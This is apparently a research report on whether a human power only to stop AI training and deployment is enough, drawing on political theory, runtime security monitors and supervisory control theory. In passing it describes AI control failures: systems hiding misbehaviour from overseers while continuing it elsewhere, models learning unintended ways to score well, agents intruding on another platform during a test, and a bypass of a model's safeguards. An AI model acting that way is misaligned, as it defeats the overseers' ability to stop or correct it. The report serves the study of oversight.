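# Human power to halt AI training and deployment, and whether a power only to stop is enough

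## The power to stop and the power to originate

People may have the power to prevent, pause or end an artificial intelligence (AI) system's training or operation, and a separate power to choose what the system is and what it does. Many rules and proposals grant only the power to stop. For instance, a regulator might be able to block a model's release but have no say over what the developer builds instead. This limited power is appealing because rejecting a system takes less knowledge than designing a better one, and because a power to reject seems harder to abuse. It is less clear whether the power to stop is enough, and that depends partly on the stage of a model's life at which it is used.

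### How developers make and use a model

A current AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. They start with weights that are more or less random, feed the model an enormous quantity of text, and have it predict each fragment from the ones before it. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have made those predictions better. This stage, called pretraining, can take weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model can continue almost any text and has gained a good deal of knowledge and skill, but it is not yet much use as an assistant.

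Much of the training after pretraining is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as a programming job, and a person, a scoring program or another model rates the attempt. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make highly rated behaviour more likely. Nobody has to supply the right answer, but because the adjustments depend on the score, a model can also learn ways of scoring well that its developer never wanted. In this report, a training run is any computation that produces or changes a model's weights, including both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

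Developers save a model's weights at intervals during a training run. Each saved set, called a checkpoint, is a collection of ordinary computer files. Developers can resume an interrupted run from the last checkpoint, so an interruption loses little progress. Anyone who obtains the files can also copy them and run the model on any hardware with enough capacity, so switching off a machine stops only the copy running on it.

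Deployment means putting a model to use, whether by the public or inside the company that made it. Internal use usually comes first, with staff having the model write code, run tests or help build its successor. Blocking public release does not stop this internal use. If the developer releases the model publicly but keeps the weights on its own servers and answers customers' requests, it can end the service quickly, but once it publishes the weights, nobody can call them back.

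The last case is agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through tools, for example by searching the web, running programs, sending messages or spending money. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) describes agentic systems as combinations of language models with tools, credentials (the passwords and keys that open other systems), cloud infrastructure and human users. Different people control different parts, and Perez worries that stopping one part may leave the activity running elsewhere. In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face detected an intrusion by OpenAI's agents and cut it off without knowing where it came from. Hugging Face could close its own systems to the agents, but shutting them down was up to OpenAI, which took another four days to trace the intrusion to its own test.

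### Two powers

The stop power is the authority and practical ability to prevent, pause or end an AI system's training or operation. The overseer is the person or body that holds this power, which requires both authority and ability. A court that orders a company to withdraw published weights has the authority but very little ability to stop their use. A night-shift engineer with access to the servers may be able to stop a system but have little authority to do so. The power to originate is the authority and practical ability to choose what is built or done, such as setting a system's goals, ordering repairs or retraining a model.

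Montesquieu drew this distinction in Book 11 of *The Spirit of Laws* (1748), where he separates a "power of resolving" from a "power of rejecting". Modern writers tend to call these a power to enact and a power to prevent. Resolving means ordaining something by one's own authority or amending what others have ordained. Rejecting means annulling what someone else has resolved. Someone who can reject can also approve, but Montesquieu thinks approval only declares that the holder does not intend to use the veto this time.

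Montesquieu gives only a veto to those he does not trust with more power. A hereditary nobility might be tempted to follow its own interests, so on matters like taxation, where there is much to gain by corrupting it, he would let it reject laws but not make them. He gives the king a veto over legislation so that the king can defend his own office, but thinks liberty would be lost if the king could also legislate. Similar reasoning supports giving a government only the power to stop AI, because officials who can halt a powerful system but do nothing else with it would have a harder time using it for their own ends.

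Montesquieu did not think every veto wise, though. The tribunes of Rome could stop the execution of laws as well as their passage, and he called that power faulty and blamed it for "infinite mischief". Executive business often consists of momentary operations, and interrupting one is different from declining a proposal. The same difference applies when someone has to decide whether to stop an AI agent halfway through moving a hospital's records.

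Saying that an overseer "can stop" an AI leaves most of the arrangement unspecified. Perez breaks a stop into four parts: what people can technically interrupt, who may stop what, what evidence justifies stopping, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. Legislators have not settled these questions. Members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, and Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that it remains unclear who would pull such a switch, what it would shut off, and when pulling it would be justified.

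### Forms of stopping

"Stop" covers at least six different acts. An overseer can refuse permission for a training run or release that may not begin without its approval. It can interrupt an activity under way, such as an agent's task. It can also impose a pause, which is an interruption that everyone expects to end. A pause therefore needs a resumption condition, meaning what someone must show before the activity may restart, because otherwise it lasts only until people lose patience.

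Slowing leaves the activity running at a lower rate, for example under a cap on the computing power a developer may use in a year. It is the weakest form, and it does little about a system that is already misbehaving. Perez makes this point about the calls in the summer and autumn of 2026 for developers to "pace" their work. Those calls concern how fast capabilities grow and leave open how to stop a system in operation. Withdrawing takes a deployed model out of use while the developer keeps the weights. Deleting destroys the weights and is the only form nobody can reverse, but it works only if every copy is destroyed.

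The forms also differ in what happens when the overseer is asleep, busy or undecided. If a developer needs prior permission, the overseer's inaction blocks training or deployment, whereas under every other form it lets them proceed. For that reason alone, two regimes could give the same official the same formal right to say no and produce opposite results.

### Three hard cases

Real orders seldom consist of the word "stop". A rough test helps to sort them: could the developer obey by leaving the system switched off and touching nothing? If so, the order stays within the stop power. If obedience requires somebody to build or run something, the overseer has begun to originate. (Deletion fails the test on a literal reading, since somebody has to erase the files. But it chooses nothing about what exists or happens afterwards, so it seems right to leave it among the stops.)

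The first case is a regulator who tells a developer, "you may release it once you add a safeguard." The developer can comply by never releasing the model, so under the test this is a stop with a condition for resuming. Montesquieu's account of approval supports that reading, since the overseer has only said in advance when it will not use its veto. His remark about amending supports the opposite reading, because an overseer who dictates the safeguard is rewriting the proposal. Which reading fits depends largely on how the order is worded. A regulator who says "Show us that this way around your safeguards no longer works" specifies a result and leaves the engineering to the developer. One who says "Install this filter, trained on these examples, at this threshold" is specifying a design, which goes beyond stopping, and ought to know whether the filter works.

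The episode closest to this case is Anthropic's withdrawal of its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, after a US export-control directive. The model returned once the company had trained a classifier (a model that screens requests) to block the known bypass. Anthropic built this remedy, and Perez does not describe the government designing it. In practice, however, the power to stop is harder to separate from the power to originate than it is on paper. A company that loses money every day its product is off the market will build whatever it believes will lift the block, so an overseer who drops hints may get a design without ordering one.

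An order to return to an earlier model more clearly goes beyond a power only to stop. The developer must stop running the present model and run a particular older one in its place, so leaving everything off would disobey the order. Somebody also has to judge that the older model is the better one to run. It may have flaws that the newer one fixed, or may not work with tools that customers have since connected.

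An exception arises when the developer has arranged beforehand for the older model to take over whenever the newer one stops. The overseer can then bring back the older model with a veto alone, without a separate order. Fable 5 had something like this for single requests. As Perez describes it, classifiers diverted questions touching on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. But someone still has to originate such a fallback beforehand, while there is time to do it well.

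An order to preserve a model's weights is an order to stop deletion. The developer can mostly obey it by leaving the files alone. Preservation also keeps the overseer's later options open, because investigators can examine a preserved model, and nobody can resume or restore a deleted one. However, the danger remains, since a thief could copy the files. If the order also requires the developer to guard the weights against theft, keep hardware able to run them, or give investigators a copy, it demands work and so goes slightly beyond stopping. Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance and found that none fully specifies what people must preserve after a stop or when operation may resume.

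The first case stays within the stop power as long as the condition is stated as a result. The second goes beyond it unless a fallback already exists, and the third stays within it until upkeep begins. Orders that go further can still be legitimate and may be what the situation needs, but they require skills and authority that a pure overseer does not have.

### The off switch in Turing and Wiener

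In a BBC radio talk, *Can digital computers think?* (1951), the mathematician Alan Turing said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people kept such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, they would as a species feel greatly humbled. Turing was discussing human pride and mentioned the switch in passing, but his remark describes the arrangement at issue here, in which the machines do the better thinking and people control the power supply. The difficulty is that people would have to recognize the strategic moments despite being less intelligent than the machine.

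Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he granted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but he warned that "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." Machines act faster than people do, so a machine may have finished before its operators grasp what it is doing.

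Wiener borrows a comparison from neurology. A patient with paralysis cannot move his muscles. A patient with locomotor ataxia has sound muscles and motor nerves, but he cannot stand up either, because he receives no signals from his limbs about their position. An overseer with a working switch and no information is in the ataxic patient's position. Wiener also gives the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Nothing in the factory resists its owner, but he is bankrupt before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier.

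Wiener thought learning machines made the problem worse. By 1960, checkers programs that adjusted their strategy based on past games could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, and tricks that had once defeated such a program might stop working. He thought their makers already no longer had completely effective control of these programs.

Wiener also writes that if people cannot efficiently interfere with a machine once it has started, they "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. The two powers can partly substitute for each other, since a reliable stop lets people start a system whose goals they have specified imperfectly.

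### A veto with causes of its own

A debate in neuroscience offers a close model of someone who can refuse to act but cannot initiate action. In *Do We Have Free Will?*, Libet (1999) reviews his experiments on people who flicked a wrist whenever they felt like it and used a fast clock to note when they first became aware of the wish to move. Electrical activity in their brains began building about 550 milliseconds before the muscle moved, but they reported the wish only about 200 milliseconds before, or 150 after Libet's correction for reporting errors. He concluded that the brain starts the act unconsciously, but that people become aware of the wish in time to cancel it. They have only about 100 milliseconds to do so, because the rest of the cortex can no longer stop the movement in the last 50.

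Libet's evidence for the veto is weaker than his evidence for the timing. Participants said that they sometimes felt an urge and suppressed it, but the equipment started recording only when a muscle fired, so it missed those occasions. Libet did show that people who prepared to move at a pre-arranged time could cancel the movement in the last 100 to 200 milliseconds, after the preparatory activity had built up. The review *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes a later experiment by Schultze-Kraft and colleagues, who used a computer to detect this activity as it happened and flash a stop signal. People could cancel the movement if the signal came more than 200 milliseconds before it, but not after that point of no return.

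Libet recognized that the decision to veto may have unconscious causes too. If it does, the conscious mind merely learns of a refusal that other processes produced. He answered that a veto is a control function, different in kind from becoming aware of a wish, and that no experiment had shown that it needs unconscious preparation. Yet he conceded that the factors on which the veto rests may develop unconsciously. In *There Is No Free Won't*, Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013) looked for such preparation. Their participants responded to a cue by pressing a key, either at once or after the shortest possible delay, and on some trials chose freely between the two. Averaged over 13 people, brain activity shortly before the cue differed according to which they went on to do. This undercuts the idea that a veto has no prior cause, but the evidence is only suggestive, because the participants delayed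 a movement rather than cancelling it, and the researchers sorted the free choices into quick and delayed by reaction time alone.

An AI overseer is in roughly the position Libet gave the conscious will. She has limited time to refuse a proposal from a process that she did not start and mostly cannot see. Her refusal also has causes, such as test results, logs of the system's activity, and perhaps the system's own explanation of its plan. Whatever such causes imply for free will, they are not a defect here, because a veto that depended on nothing would protect nobody. A problem arises when her evidence comes from the system she is judging. Whatever shapes what the system shows her then also shapes her decision, so she may be free to refuse but never see a reason to.

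### Five conditions

Suppose people want to avert some particular harm from an AI system, and the stop power is all they have. It is enough if five things hold:

1. The harm needs a step that people can block.
2. They recognise the danger before that step.
3. The default outcome is acceptable. The default outcome is the state of affairs that follows if the overseer blocks and nobody does anything else.
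4. The system does not adapt around the block. Adaptation means a change in a system's behaviour caused by being stopped, or by the prospect of it, through training or through the system's own reasoning.
5. Someone entitled to stop the system will do so.

The arrangement is this report's own, though most of its parts have appeared already. Timely recognition is Wiener's concern, and the tribunes' mischief is an example of an unacceptable default. "Enough" here means only that people avert the harm without having to choose what is built or done instead. It does not mean that they get any of the benefits the system might have brought.

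If the harm has to pass through a step that can be blocked, the overseer sees it coming and acts, and the block holds, then the step does not happen. The default outcome happens instead, and by assumption it is acceptable. A critic might fairly reply that this is nearly a truism, since the conditions include almost everything one could want. The difficulty is in finding out whether they hold for a given system, and each can fail separately. Once a model's weights are published, there is no longer a step to block. A trigger, meaning the evidence or event that should lead to a stop, can arrive after the damage. Halting one company may leave a less careful rival in the lead, a default outcome few people would choose. An official with full authority and good evidence can decide that stopping would be too politically damaging.

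The conditions can also fail together. A system that learns which behaviour gets it stopped may show less of that behaviour to the people watching while continuing it elsewhere. In that case, the failure of the fourth condition causes the second to fail too.

When one of the conditions fails, people may be lucky and avoid disaster, but they can no longer rely on the power to stop alone. If a hospital cannot function without the system, someone must provide a substitute before anyone can safely switch it off. If the danger becomes apparent too late, someone must build better tests or a slower system. A body that can only refuse cannot make these decisions about what to build.

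## What blocking alone can guarantee

Researchers in computer security and control engineering have worked out what an overseer that can only block can guarantee. Their overseers are small programs that oversee other programs, factory machines and, in one case, a cat and a mouse in a maze. The results are theorems, so they also apply to an AI system wherever their assumptions hold. The theorems bear mainly on the first two of the five conditions, a blockable step and timely recognition.

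### A monitor that can only end a program

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that follow a running program step by step and end it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls work this way, as do the parts of an operating system that check whether a program may open a file. Such a monitor has a record of what the program has done and is about to do, but no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

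Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce at most safety properties. A safety property is a requirement that some bad thing never happens, for example that an agent never sends a message after reading a private file. A liveness property is a requirement that some good thing eventually happens, for example that the agent eventually finishes its job. (These are technical terms, and the "bad thing" in a safety property may be quite harmless.)

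The monitor for the private-file rule has two states. It starts in the first, where the program may do anything, and moves to the second when the program reads a file. From then on, it ends the program if the program tries to send a message.

The monitor follows one run of the program at a time, so the rule has to sort individual runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Because the monitor cannot look ahead and the program might halt at any moment, it has to end the program as soon as the history is unacceptable, even if the next step would have put things right. It can therefore enforce only rules under which an unacceptable history never becomes acceptable again. It also has to act after a finite number of steps, so every unacceptable run must become unacceptable at some definite point. Any rule that meets all these requirements is a safety property.

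In symbols, let P be the set of acceptable runs, and write στ for the run σ followed by the run τ. P is a safety property if every run σ outside P has a finite beginning σ′ such that

σ′τ ∉ P for every continuation τ.

P is a liveness property if every finite run σ has at least one continuation τ such that

στ ∈ P.

The second formula shows why blocking is useless for liveness. However long the good thing has failed to happen, it may still happen, so the monitor never reaches a point where the rule has definitely been broken. If the monitor ends the program anyway, the good thing can no longer happen.

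Schneider gives the example of an online shop that should deliver what a customer has paid for. Once the shop has taken the money, a monitor can block it from doing anything except deliver, but cannot make it deliver, because the shop can do nothing at all. A regulator with only the power to stop is in much the same position when a developer has promised to repair a flawed model. It can keep the model off the market until the repair is ready, but it cannot make the developer do the repair.

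Other requirements are out of reach because they compare runs with one another. Suppose a program must reveal nothing about a secret. Its output reveals something if a different secret would have led to a different output, and nobody can tell that from a single run. For the same reason, no monitor of this kind could enforce a rule that a model must behave the same way whether or not people are testing it. A monitor can at best enforce a stricter rule that implies the one people want, such as a ban on all output after the program has read the secret.

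Several monitors can run on the same program and together enforce all their rules. Making a rule stricter also preserves a safety property, because ruling out more runs can never break it. An overseer who is unsure where the danger begins can therefore block more runs than necessary and still prevent the harm, which supports the idea that rejecting takes less knowledge than designing. Schneider adds that stricter rules may have a significant drawback, since the extreme case is a monitor that allows no runs at all.

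### Holding actions back

Practical monitors often do more than halt a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker compared two types of monitor in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). Like Schneider's monitors, a truncation automaton can only allow an action or halt the program. An edit automaton can suppress an action the program attempts or insert one on its behalf. Ligatti and colleagues required both types to turn every run into one that obeys the rule, and to leave unchanged any run that already obeys it.

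They proved that truncation automata can enforce every safety property for which a computer can check whether a finite run complies, and for which a run where nothing happens counts as compliant. The second requirement excludes only a rule that every run breaks. Under a safety property, a run that stops before the bad thing happens is always acceptable, however much damage stopping does. The third of the five conditions, an acceptable default outcome, is therefore an assumption of the definition.

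If a monitor halts an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records from one database to another, the doctors are left with two half-filled databases, even if the agent obeyed the rule "never delete a record that has no copy". Adding a rule that every move must be completed once it has begun would not help, because a truncation automaton cannot enforce it. The agent breaches that rule during the move and complies with it afterwards, so the rule is not a safety property.

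An edit automaton can ensure that the records are either all moved or all left in place. It holds back each action of the move while letting the agent carry on as if the action had taken effect. Once the agent has completed the move, the automaton releases all the actions together. If the agent never completes it, the records stay where they were. Database software uses the same idea to ensure that a bank transfer does not take money from one account without adding it to the other.

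Ligatti and colleagues describe a class of rules, which they call infinite renewal properties, that edit automata can enforce by this method, subject to the same two provisos. An infinite run obeys such a rule exactly when it keeps returning to compliance, meaning that infinitely many of its beginnings comply. The class includes every safety property and some liveness properties, such as the rule that a program which does anything at all must eventually perform an audit. The automaton enforces this rule by withholding all of the program's actions until it attempts the audit.

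The rule also counts a program as compliant if it never attempts the audit, because such a program has no effect on the outside world. Blocking alone still cannot guarantee other liveness properties, such as that a program keeps running forever, or that it eventually closes every file it opens when there are several files.

Holding an action back and later letting it through only delays it, so this seems to stay within the power to stop. Inserting an action the program never attempted is a small use of the power to originate, because someone has to choose the action.

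The method also fails when an action's result depends on the outside world. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of email. A monitor cannot pretend to send a message, see what the program does with the reply, and then decide whether to send it, because no reply will come until the message is sent. Delaying an action may also change its effect. The method is therefore well suited to an agent that edits files on its developer's own computers, but poorly suited to one that writes to strangers and spends money. The monitor can only allow or block many of that second agent's actions as they come.

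### Events that nobody can block

Schneider's theorem limits monitors to enforcing safety properties, but a monitor cannot enforce all of them. One example is the requirement that no user ever wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because nothing can undo a breach. A monitor cannot enforce it by ending the program, because time keeps passing. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, a monitor can enforce it, because no more steps occur after the program ends.

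*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) builds this point into the theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. One example rule forbids logins for three units of time after a failure. The monitor can prevent neither the failure nor the passage of time, but it can block the logins, so it can enforce the rule. Another rule requires the system to deliver on every request within three units of time. The monitor cannot enforce this rule, because the breach occurs when the deadline passes, and the monitor cannot stop time from passing.

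The monitor could avoid the problem by refusing the request in the first place, but it would then also turn away requests that the system was going to meet on time. Basin and colleagues do not allow this, since they require a monitor to let every compliant run proceed.

An older theory drops that requirement and asks how much the overseer has to give up. Ramadge and Wonham, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), began what engineers now call supervisory control theory, and they set out its main results in a survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989). They treat a system as something that produces events one after another, such as a machine starting a job, finishing it or breaking down. A supervisor follows the history of events and decides at each point which events to disable. It cannot disable all of them, though. A breakdown is one example of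 an event beyond its control, and the loss of a message in a network is another. Nor can it make any event happen. (In a later extension, Golaszewski and Ramadge, in *Control of Discrete Event Processes with Forced Events*, added events that a controller can force.)

Suppose the designers have a set of histories they are willing to permit. A supervisor can hold the system to exactly that set only if no event beyond its control leads from a permitted history to a forbidden one. Ramadge and Wonham call this condition controllability. In symbols, let L be the set of all histories the system can produce and U the set of events the supervisor cannot disable. Let K be the set of permitted histories, including all their beginnings. K is controllable if

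KU ∩ L ⊆ K.

Here KU is the set of histories formed by adding one uncontrollable event to the end of a permitted history, and the intersection with L keeps only those that can occur. The condition requires all of these to be permitted too. Ramadge and Wonham proved that, if K is not empty, a supervisor that produces exactly K exists if and only if K meets this condition.

If K fails, the designers have to shrink it by forbidding every permitted history that is one uncontrollable event away from a forbidden one. This may leave an earlier history one uncontrollable event away from a newly forbidden one, so the designers repeat the check until nothing changes. This moves the block back to the last event the supervisor can disable while it can still prevent the harm.

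This procedure gives a single best answer because combining two controllable sets of histories produces another controllable set. K therefore contains one largest controllable set, which restricts the system as little as possible while still guaranteeing the rule. Wonham and Ramadge showed in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language* that a computer can find this set in a finite number of rounds when finite machines can represent both the system and the rule. The set may be empty. In that case, uncontrollable events could cause the harm before the supervisor can block anything, so no supervisor can guarantee the rule.

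A supervisor that disables everything it can will often leave the system stuck. Ramadge and Wonham mark certain histories as completed tasks, and they call a system nonblocking if it can always still reach one of them. In an example from their survey, a cat and a mouse move through five rooms. The supervisor can open and close every door except one cat door, which always stays open. It must keep the animals in separate rooms and make sure that both can always get back to where they started. The least restrictive solution lets either animal go out first and then shuts the other one in. If the mouse is outside, it may enter only rooms from which it can get home.

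Even two well-designed supervisors can bring a system to a standstill when they act together. For example, one regulator might forbid the release of any model that outsiders have not tested, while another forbids giving outsiders access to unreleased models. A developer could comply with either rule alone and still release a model, but could not release any under both. A monitor in Schneider's sense would detect no violation, because no forbidden event would occur.

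### An example with stolen weights

The following example is this report's own. A developer has a harmless model, with its weights in storage. One more round of training would make the model dangerous, say by making it good at designing weapons. Four events can occur:

- **Train further:** the developer runs the extra round, and the dangerous weights now exist in the memory of the training chips.
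- **Save weights:** the developer writes the new weights to storage.
- **Weights are copied out:** an intruder copies whatever is in storage.
- **Release:** the developer offers its newest model to customers. It needs a saved copy to do this, and the project is then complete.

The supervisor can disable any of these except the third, since an intruder acts without permission. The rule forbids anyone to copy out the dangerous weights. Theft of the harmless ones is regrettable, but the rule allows it.

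The supervisor cannot step in when someone tries to steal the weights, so it has to act before the developer has both trained and saved. Let t, s and c stand for the first three events. If the history ts (train, then save) is permitted, c can follow it and produce the forbidden history tsc. A set of permitted histories that includes ts but not tsc is therefore not controllable, and the supervisor has to forbid ts as well, by disabling "save weights" after the extra training.

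With that block in place, an intruder who breaks in after the training finds only the old, harmless weights in storage. The theft rule holds, but the developer has a new model that it can neither save nor release, and no permitted event leads to a completed project. To keep the system nonblocking, the supervisor must also disable the earlier event "train further", so that the developer can release the harmless model and finish. Enforcing the theft rule while still letting the project finish therefore requires banning the training that would create a model worth stealing.

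The example assumes that intruders can reach only the storage. If they could also read the memory of the training chips, they could commit the theft directly after the extra round. The history t would then fail the test by itself, and the supervisor would have to block the training even if leaving the developer stuck were acceptable.

This answer may seem excessive because the theory has no probabilities in it, so a theft with a one-in-a-million chance counts as much as a near certainty. A developer with excellent security might reasonably decide to train anyway, but it would be accepting a risk and could not claim that its power to stop rules the theft out.

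Better security can change what blocking alone can guarantee, as well as make theft less likely. If the developer's systems could reliably refuse every attempt to copy the weights, the supervisor could disable the event "weights are copied out" and would not need to block training or saving. But somebody has to design and build those systems first, so people's ability to stop copying later depends on the power to originate.

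### Blocking a system while it learns

In Ramadge and Wonham's theory, what a system can do is fixed from the start. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) applies the theory to reinforcement learning. Chen's learner continually updates its estimate of the value of each action in each situation, using the rewards it has collected. For the type of learning Chen considers, these estimates are guaranteed to become correct only if the learner keeps trying every action in every situation. If a supervisor permanently bans an action in some situation, that guarantee no longer holds, and the learner may settle on a worse way of doing the task.

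Chen's supervisor avoids this by taking into account how the learner reached a situation, so it may disable an action on one visit and allow it on another. Chen proved that the learner can still find the best solution to the original, unrestricted task if and only if, for every situation short of the goal and every action, at least one permitted route leads to that situation and then allows that action.

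Two rules for a learner on a four-by-four grid show the difference. The learner starts in the top left corner and must reach the bottom right. Under the first rule, it may not step right twice in a row. This rule passes Chen's test. For instance, the learner can still try stepping right from the second square of the top row if it got there by going down, right and up. Under the second rule, it may step right only immediately after stepping down. No downward step ends in the top row, so the learner can never try stepping right there, and the rule fails the test. A badly chosen rule can also leave the learner with no permitted action, which ends the attempt early.

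This preserves the learner's ability to master the task as if nobody had restricted it, which is useful when the restriction is temporary. Chen mentions a wheeled robot with a faulty motor drive, which might break down if it turns right twice in a row while learning. But blocking may not teach lasting restraint. A learner that never turns right twice in a row during training can still learn a solution that includes doing so, and may use it once someone removes the supervisor.

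A rule that always blocks an action in a given situation necessarily fails Chen's test, because the learner never tries the action there and so is not guaranteed to find the best solution to the original task. Whether losing that guarantee matters depends on the purpose of the ban.

Chen's result is a proof illustrated with small grids, and its assumptions are strong. The supervisor can disable every action, so nothing like the theft of weights arises, and checking a rule in advance requires a complete map of a deterministic environment. Reinforcement learning for language models differs greatly from this setting. A language model meets too many situations to try every action in each, and it applies what it learns in one to others, so blocking its actions may change its behaviour in ways the theorem does not cover.

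### What the overseer has to know

All of these results assume that somebody has already written down a rule. Ramadge and Wonham say in their survey that they have not addressed how to obtain it. The rule in the stolen-weights example depended mostly on the word "dangerous", and the theory doesn't help decide which weights are dangerous.

Even a rule that looks precise may have gaps. Schneider points out that a ban on sending messages works only if the people who write it have found every way to send one, including ways "buried deep within the bowels" of the program. An AI agent with web access can pass on the contents of a file by putting them in the address of a web page it requests. A monitor that looks only for emails would let the request through.

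The monitor also needs a correct and complete record of what the system does. Wiener's ataxic patient lacks such a record, because his muscles are sound but he gets no signals from his limbs. The system must also be unable to tamper with the monitor. If two histories look the same to the monitor, it has to make the same decision after both. If it cannot tell a training round that will make a model dangerous from one that will not, it must block both or allow both, and only blocking both rules out the harm.

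*On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems* (Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that finding the right policy is in general intractable when the supervisor observes the system imperfectly, meaning that the computation required can grow beyond any practical limit. Perfect observation does not remove every difficulty, because the number of possible states multiplies with each component added.

How much an overseer must know about the system's possible behaviour depends on what it can block. Schneider's monitor doesn't need to predict what a program might do, because checking each step as it comes is enough as long as the monitor can refuse any step. Chen also found that a supervisor able to disable every action can enforce a rule without knowing anything about the learner's environment. If the supervisor can't block some events, it has to know which of them could follow from the system's current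 state, which is why the controllability condition includes the set L. If the designers leave a possible route to harm out of L, their proof is correct for the model but does not hold for the real system. If they are unsure and add every route they can imagine, they are safer but have to block more.

The first condition therefore requires every route to the harm to contain a step that people can block, before the point from which uncontrollable events could bring about the harm. The last such step also sets the deadline for the second condition. An overseer who can refuse the harmful act itself only has to recognise it when the system attempts it, but one who has to block much earlier must predict what will follow. In the stolen-weights example, watching for intruders would not help, because the overseer has to know what a round of training will produce before it begins. But developers learn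 much of what a model can do by testing it afterwards, when the weights already exist.

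## How the threat of a block changes what is proposed

Schneider's monitor and Ramadge and Wonham's supervisor deal with programs and machines that don't anticipate being blocked, whereas companies look ahead. A developer that expects a regulator to refuse a release can change it before asking for approval, so an overseer may influence what developers build without ever blocking anything. The extent of that influence depends largely on what would happen if the overseer did block a release.

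### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

The standard account of how the threat of a block changes proposals comes from work on school budgets. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled a committee, the "agenda setter", that proposes a budget to voters, who can accept or reject it but cannot amend it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fall-back level that the law has fixed in advance. The setter wants to spend as much as possible, so it proposes the largest budget that a majority still likes at least as much as the fall-back. The setter can threaten voters with the fall-back, and "the worse the status quo, the greater this threat." If the fall-back is no money at all, voters will approve far more than they would have chosen.

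Oregon's school districts offered a possible test of the theory. Each district could spend up to a statutory amount without voters' approval, and this was its fall-back if they rejected a larger budget. The amount grew by 6 per cent a year from a base tied to the district's spending in 1916, so two similar districts could have very different fall-backs because of what they had spent sixty years earlier. As long as both fall-backs are below what the typical voter wants, the theory predicts that the district with the lower one will end up with a budget at least as big as the other's. It also implies, oddly, that most voters may be better off if the committee can impose some tax without their approval, because a higher fall-back makes it easier for them to reject a budget they think is too big.

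The same reasoning works for an overseer and a developer. Let a line measure how loosely the developer releases an AI system. The overseer would like the release to be at 0, and the developer would like it to be at 1. Numbers below 0 stand for tighter restrictions than even the overseer wants. Each side prefers outcomes closer to its own ideal. If the overseer blocks, the default outcome is at q. She accepts any proposal that is no further from 0 than q is, so the developer obtains

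x = min(1, |q|),

which is the smaller of 1 and the distance of q from 0.

A veto is worth less to the overseer the worse its default outcome, q. If q = 0.2, she accepts anything up to 0.2, so the developer proposes exactly that. If q = 0.8, the developer proposes 0.8. Without a veto, the developer would have released at 1, so the veto brings the outcome 0.8 closer to her ideal in the first case but only 0.2 closer in the second. If q is 1 or more, the veto gains her nothing.

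Only the distance between q and the overseer's preferred point matters, so q = −0.8 also leads to a release at 0.8. A negative q arises when blocking takes away something the overseer values, such as a tool that hospitals use to defend their networks. She then accepts a release far looser than she wants because losing the tool would be just as bad.

Whenever the default outcome q is within 1 of the overseer's ideal, she ends up exactly as well off as if she had blocked, and the developer keeps the whole gain from their agreement. If she could amend the proposal as well as refuse it, she would choose 0. The remaining distance from 0 is her loss from being unable to make proposals herself. That loss shrinks if somebody improves the default outcome beforehand, for instance by preparing a fallback system that moves q from 0.8 to 0.2.

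In this model the overseer never blocks anything, because the developer knows what she will accept. So a regulator with no refusals on record may have had a great deal of influence or none.

### Beyond a single offer

Romer and Rosenthal's 1978 model allows one vote and assumes that everyone is fully informed. Their follow-up, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), considers uncertain turnout and a setter who can exploit a sequence of elections.

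A developer that can propose again after a refusal has little to lose by asking for too much at first. But the overseer then has a reason to refuse an offer she would have accepted as final, since a better one may follow. The developer can keep the whole gain only if she believes its offer is its last. Otherwise, the result depends largely on which side loses less by waiting. The consequences of a refusal can also change over time, because blocking a service does more harm once customers depend on it.

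The developer usually knows more than the overseer about what it is proposing. Suppose the overseer's ideal is 0, a block would leave things at −0.5, and the release might be at 0.2 or at 0.9. If she thinks both equally likely, the release is on average 0.55 from her ideal, farther than the 0.5 she gets by blocking, so she blocks it. She does this even when the release is at 0.2, which both sides prefer to the default. If she puts the chance of 0.9 at only two in five, the average falls to 0.48 and she allows the release, even when it is at 0.9. A developer with a good release therefore has a reason to let outsiders test it.

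The value of q depends on rivals the overseer cannot block. If blocking one company would send its customers to an unrestricted product at 0.9, q is 0.9 and the veto improves the outcome by only 0.1.

There may also be more than one overseer. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as anyone whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Adding a veto player can shrink the set of outcomes that everyone accepts but can't enlarge it, and the agenda setter has to choose from that set. Setting the agenda therefore matters less when there are many veto players who want different things.

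Suppose the default, q, is −0.8, so that a single overseer with her ideal at 0 would accept a release at 0.8. A stricter agency with its ideal at −0.5 would accept only outcomes between −0.8 and −0.2. If its approval is also required, the best the developer can get is −0.2. The original overseer gains from this, because −0.2 is much closer to her ideal than 0.8. But if the agency's ideal were −0.8, it would reject every change, and the original overseer would be left with the default.

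### Stop orders and licences

If an overseer does nothing, a release goes ahead under a rule that relies on stop orders but is blocked under a licence requirement. The two rules would give the same result if overseers had full information and could act without effort or risk. In practice, an overseer has to gather evidence, persuade colleagues and perhaps defend herself in court.

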